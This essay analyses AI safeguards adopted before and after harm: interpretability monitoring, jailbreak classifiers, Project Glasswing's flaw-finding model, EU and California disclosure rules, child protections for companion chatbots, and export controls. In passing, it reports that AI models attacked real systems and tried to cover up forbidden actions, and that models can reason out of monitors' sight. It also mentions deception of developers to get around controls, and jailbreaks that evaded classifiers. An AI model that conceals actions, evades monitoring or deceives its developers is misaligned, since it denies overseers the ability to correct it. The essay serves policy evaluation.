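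At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its ambition to understand fully how models work and would concentrate on problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to break models down into parts that people could understand and show how those parts produce behaviour, but over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

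One reason was that a complete account had proved difficult. Another method, translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, was going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The need for them had also grown. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

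The team lowered its estimate of e in the earlier formula for one kind of research while p was rising. These changes have opposite effects on estimated value, so a switch to less ambitious tools doesn't mean the team now considers interpretability less valuable. A tool that catches 30% of problems this year may be worth more than a 10% chance of one that catches nearly all of them in ten years, particularly if developers expect to release much more capable models in the meantime.

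One argument against the change is that if every team works on what helps within 18 months, nobody may develop the deeper understanding that later models could require. Two leading teams reached the same conclusion, which is some evidence that the older programme was progressing too slowly. But they read each other's work and face similar pressures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

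Anthropic will almost certainly miss its 2025 goal if "by 2027" meant the start of that year, given Lindsey's assessment of the tools. If it meant the end, the company still has a year, but there is no agreed list for judging what counts as "most model problems." Anthropic could make the forecast easier to judge by having one group plant, say, 100 different faults in its models and another group search for them without being told what they are. If the second group found only 20, that would be fairly clear evidence that the tools could not yet do what Amodei hoped. Even if it found 80, the tools might still miss faults that nobody had planted.

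## AI safeguards adopted before harm and after it

Since 2025, developers and governments have adopted several AI safeguards before anyone had suffered the harm they were meant to prevent, and several others after deaths, lawsuits or scandals. A few have been in use long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects.

### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, and said it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. The company's policy requires these protections for a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic noted in its announcement that the policy also requires them until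 the company has determined that a model is well below that level of capability.

Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stand in for parts of making a weapon, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also found it fundamentally different from any model they had tried. Neither finding measured how likely an attack was. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not need the same protections.

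The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users send and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material about biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic concentrated on these because an attacker would need help with many steps over a long period, and a single leaked fact would be of little use. Slower monitoring systems look for what the classifiers miss. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without safeguards. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a theft because the weights are very large files.

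Anthropic published no total cost for its classifiers, but later work shows part of the burden falling quickly. A research version had added about 23% to computing costs and raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at the company, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer design, which Anthropic says needs about 1% more computing. Many companies under environmental rules have also found cheaper ways to comply.

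Wrongly blocked requests were a bigger problem for a later model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that, in testing, cut switches to a weaker model after biology questions by about 85%. Before the update, people who wanted help with laboratory results or symptoms could trigger a switch. Most of the switches had therefore probably been false alarms. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the safeguards still catch dangerous requests, because turning them off altogether would have cut the switches by 100%.

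The benefits of these protections are harder to see than their drawbacks. Outside testers who were offered rewards found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, which Anthropic says it could fix. Later testing found two more kinds of attack that evaded the older classifiers. These results show how well the protections resist testers. The real-world attacks they are meant to prevent would be rare anyway, so a year and a half without one is almost no evidence that the protections work.

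Anthropic's second reason for acting early, to practise before the protections became necessary, has held up better. The company could switch the protections off if the model turned out not to need them, and it had a cheaper classifier by the time it had much more capable models.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model could find software flaws and write programs to exploit them better than all but the most skilled people. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to 11 large companies and organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common.

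Nobody had used Mythos in an attack, but the evidence of danger was much stronger than it had been for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos also found a flaw in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

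Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations. It estimated that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, so preventing about 0.02% of one year's losses would cover the $104 million. This is a low threshold, but the project's cost is also uncertain. Free use costs Anthropic less than the list price, but the $104 million excludes the sales Anthropic gave up and the time that software maintainers, many of them volunteers, spent on the reports.

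That time soon became the bottleneck. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company gave more detail about its own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
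| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked for the reports immediately. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was withholding details. There is good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, but outsiders can't check the claims without them.

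By October the headline figure had grown to 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Repairs to open-source software had not kept up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck isn't a neutral judge, because it sells information about software flaws. The ledger also probably undercounts repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger in September when Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, though even 421 is a very small share of the findings.

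The number of flaws also overstates the danger removed. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not describing security flaws.

Attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but the count would probably be low whether the flaws were never worth attacking or defenders found and fixed them first.

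### Did Glasswing reduce attacks?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 firms that had access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using it. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

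The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number did not change relative to other large firms outside China. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.9%. If disclosures double and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive, and says the counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

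A real benefit may take longer to appear, because by the launch attackers had probably already developed most of what they used between April and September. Mosk also finds an effect that an advance estimate could easily have missed. Independent researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China. Some of the decline may have begun earlier, but if the rest is due to Mythos, Glasswing helped protect firms that never had the model.

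*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between a developer, defenders and attackers to estimate the value of giving defenders a head start. In the game, giving defenders the AI model before the public lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, about a fifth, compared with immediate public release. Some head start was the best choice in at least 80% of the variations tried. The result supports the general idea of a head start, but a model of attackers' choices is a weaker basis for estimating the size of the benefit than a count of actual attacks.

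The actual head start was nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with filters against hacking and dangerous biology. Eighteen days earlier, the company had written that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It had also written that many companies would soon have equally capable models, which reduces what anyone gains by waiting.

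Filters and vetting have since replaced secrecy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic also offers three levels of reduced safeguards to security teams it has vetted. The Hacker News reports a test of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 hacking tasks. The filters blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for teams approved for defensive work. For teams approved to attack systems with permission, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. The filters added no protection at that level in this test, so preventing misuse there depends almost entirely on whom Anthropic approves. The test could not measure how often Anthropic approves the wrong people.

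### Duties to disclose and report

The European Union and California also acted before any AI catastrophe, but their rules for frontier developers mostly concern what a company must assess, publish and report. Duties for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act began to apply in August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess severe risks, bring in outside evaluators in most cases and report serious incidents. Deadlines for a first report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission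 could fine developers, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers.

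Legislators had expert reports and developers' own test results to go on, and compliance costs little compared with withholding a model. The benefit is limited, however, because at least 12 companies had already published safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year before, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Requiring those companies to publish a plan adds little, but requiring them to follow it may add more, because a company losing customers to a less careful rival can no longer quietly drop its promises. Nobody can yet measure an effect on catastrophes.

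### Children and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Protections for children who use them came after deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, and other families also sued. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The same month, California passed a law that requires companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

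The conversations were the most important evidence, because they showed what the chatbot had written to a child in distress. They could not show how much it had contributed to the death, and that would be hard to establish statistically. Suppose a service has a million teenage users, and six in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. Sixty of its users would die by suicide in an average year even if the service had no effect. If it raised the risk by a tenth, there would be six more deaths, which is less than the ordinary variation from year to year.

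Acting on this evidence was still reasonable because the harm was irreversible and children lost little by giving up one form of entertainment. Character.AI's loss was moderate, since by its own account under-18s were less than a tenth of its users. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, but this followed years of lawsuits, so it cannot be attributed to the age limit.

No one knows whether children are safer. Some will have lied about their age, and others will have moved to general chatbots that can play the same role. Counting the accounts Character.AI closed would not measure how many children did either.

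### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to do this to pictures of women and children and posted the results on X. The EU then added a ban on such apps to the AI Act. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and began to apply on 2 December 2026.

This case was easy in most respects because the victims could recognise themselves, nobody disputed how the harm happened, and the apps had almost no legitimate use. However, developers of general image tools have to pay for filters to prevent the same misuse.

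The ban is too new to have results, but a later evaluation could overstate its effect by counting only the apps on sale. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse images, so the number of images may fall much less than the number of apps.

The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. These duties will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply.

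### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It was using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, without any new law from Congress. That power may suit cases where a company promised a safeguard it did not provide.

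The FTC's inquiry does not directly prevent harm, and Anthropic has warned investors that it could be expensive and could force changes to its models. Its value depends on whether the FTC publishes what it learns about how safeguards failed, so that other developers can use the findings. Almost nobody will learn from the inquiry if the companies settle and the documents stay confidential.

### Do AI rules follow harm?

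Governments sometimes regulate AI before anybody gets hurt, as with SB 53 and the EU code, although people often say they act only afterward. The chatbot protections, the nudification ban and the FTC inquiry did follow harm, as did the rules on boilers and train control.

The US government's action in June 2026 fits it even less. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had cited national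 security and had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The controls were a far more drastic precaution than SB 53, and the public case for them was much weaker.

| Measure | Identifiable victims beforehand | Understanding of the mechanism | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 protections | None | Partial | Low, and falling |
| Project Glasswing | None | Good | High |
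| EU code and SB 53 | None from a catastrophe | Varies by risk | Low |
| Export controls | None | Good for hacking | High, for 18 days |
| Chatbot limits for children | Yes | Disputed | Moderate |
| Nudification ban | Yes | Complete | Low |

Only the safeguards adopted after harm followed identifiable victims, but that is nearly true by definition. The mechanism of harm was not better understood in those cases. Anthropic could demonstrate working attacks before Glasswing, whereas the chatbots' part in the deaths is still disputed. Cost does not distinguish the two groups either, since each includes both cheap and more expensive measures.

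Competition has more effect on how long a developer keeps a voluntary measure than on whether it adopts one. A narrow biology filter loses a developer few customers, so Anthropic could keep it while rivals caught up. Holding back a whole model loses the developer more business as competitors get closer. An age limit is easier to keep if the law also applies to other services children might use.

The high-risk duties are also a problem for the claim, because the EU postponed them even though the kind of harm they were meant to prevent had already happened. The Dutch tax authority, for example, had used a risk-scoring system while wrongly accusing thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The law that postponed the duties also banned nudification apps. Harm seems to produce a quick rule when the remedy is simple and few companies will defend the product. Duties that fall on thousands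 of employers and banks take much longer to come into force, even when there are victims.

A narrower version of the claim fits better. Apart from the export controls, the government rules adopted before harm require developers to assess and report risks, while those adopted after harm limit what a product may do. This is roughly the pattern to expect if legislators want stronger evidence for more expensive rules. But six cases are too few to establish that, and they may not be representative, since well-known cases are the easiest to collect.

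### What records would have to contain

Measuring a safeguard's value later requires someone to record the right data now. Counts of blocked requests are the easiest figures to publish, but they are among the least useful.

Suppose users send 10 million requests and a filter blocks 1,000, of which reviewers find that 50 were dangerous. The developer knows that 95% of the blocks were mistakes, but not how many dangerous requests got through. If reviewers then read a random 100,000 of the requests that passed and find two dangerous ones, about 200 probably passed in total, so the filter caught 50 out of 250, or 20%. If they find none, up to 300 could still have passed by the rule of three, so the filter may have caught anywhere from 14% to all of the dangerous requests. Reading more conversations would narrow the range but reduce users' privacy. What reviewers can find also depends on how long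 a company keeps its data. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Mythos models by default, and somebody planning a biological attack might take much longer than that.

A useful incident report would record:

- which version of the model was running, and which safeguards were on;
- what the person or the model did, and how far it got;
- which safeguard stopped it, or failed to;
- how anyone found out;
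- how much use the model had over the same period.

The last item is easy to forget. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third. The fourth item helps to distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in reports caused by better monitoring.

The reports should also include near misses, as they do for American nuclear plants. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that a second filter caught would not normally count, even though it helps show the value of that filter.

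Outsiders also need a reason to believe the records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, much as financial auditors do with company accounts. They point out that public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They describe four levels of assurance, the first of which is the best of current practice. The top two require auditors to rely much less on what a company tells them, and are not yet feasible. Developers change their systems constantly, which can make a finding misleading within days, so they want auditors to state when their conclusions expire.

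Anthropic's ledger gives two totals for fixes, 202 and 421. Any reader can see that they cannot both be correct, but only someone with inside access could find out why they differ. Anthropic did report on Glasswing after 45 days, within the 90 it had promised.

An audit can confirm that a filter was running and that its stated error rate is correct, but it can't show what would have happened without the filter. Evaluators need a comparison for that, and developers could often provide one by introducing a safeguard in stages. Mosk could study Glasswing only because some firms got Mythos and others didn't. Anthropic chose the firms, so part of the difference in their results may be due to how they were chosen. Choosing at random would avoid this problem. It would be wrong for a filter against biological weapons, because half of the users would go without it, but acceptable for many milder safeguards.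 A chatbot company could randomly assign teenagers to get break reminders every hour or every three hours, then compare how long they stayed online and how they were sleeping a month later.
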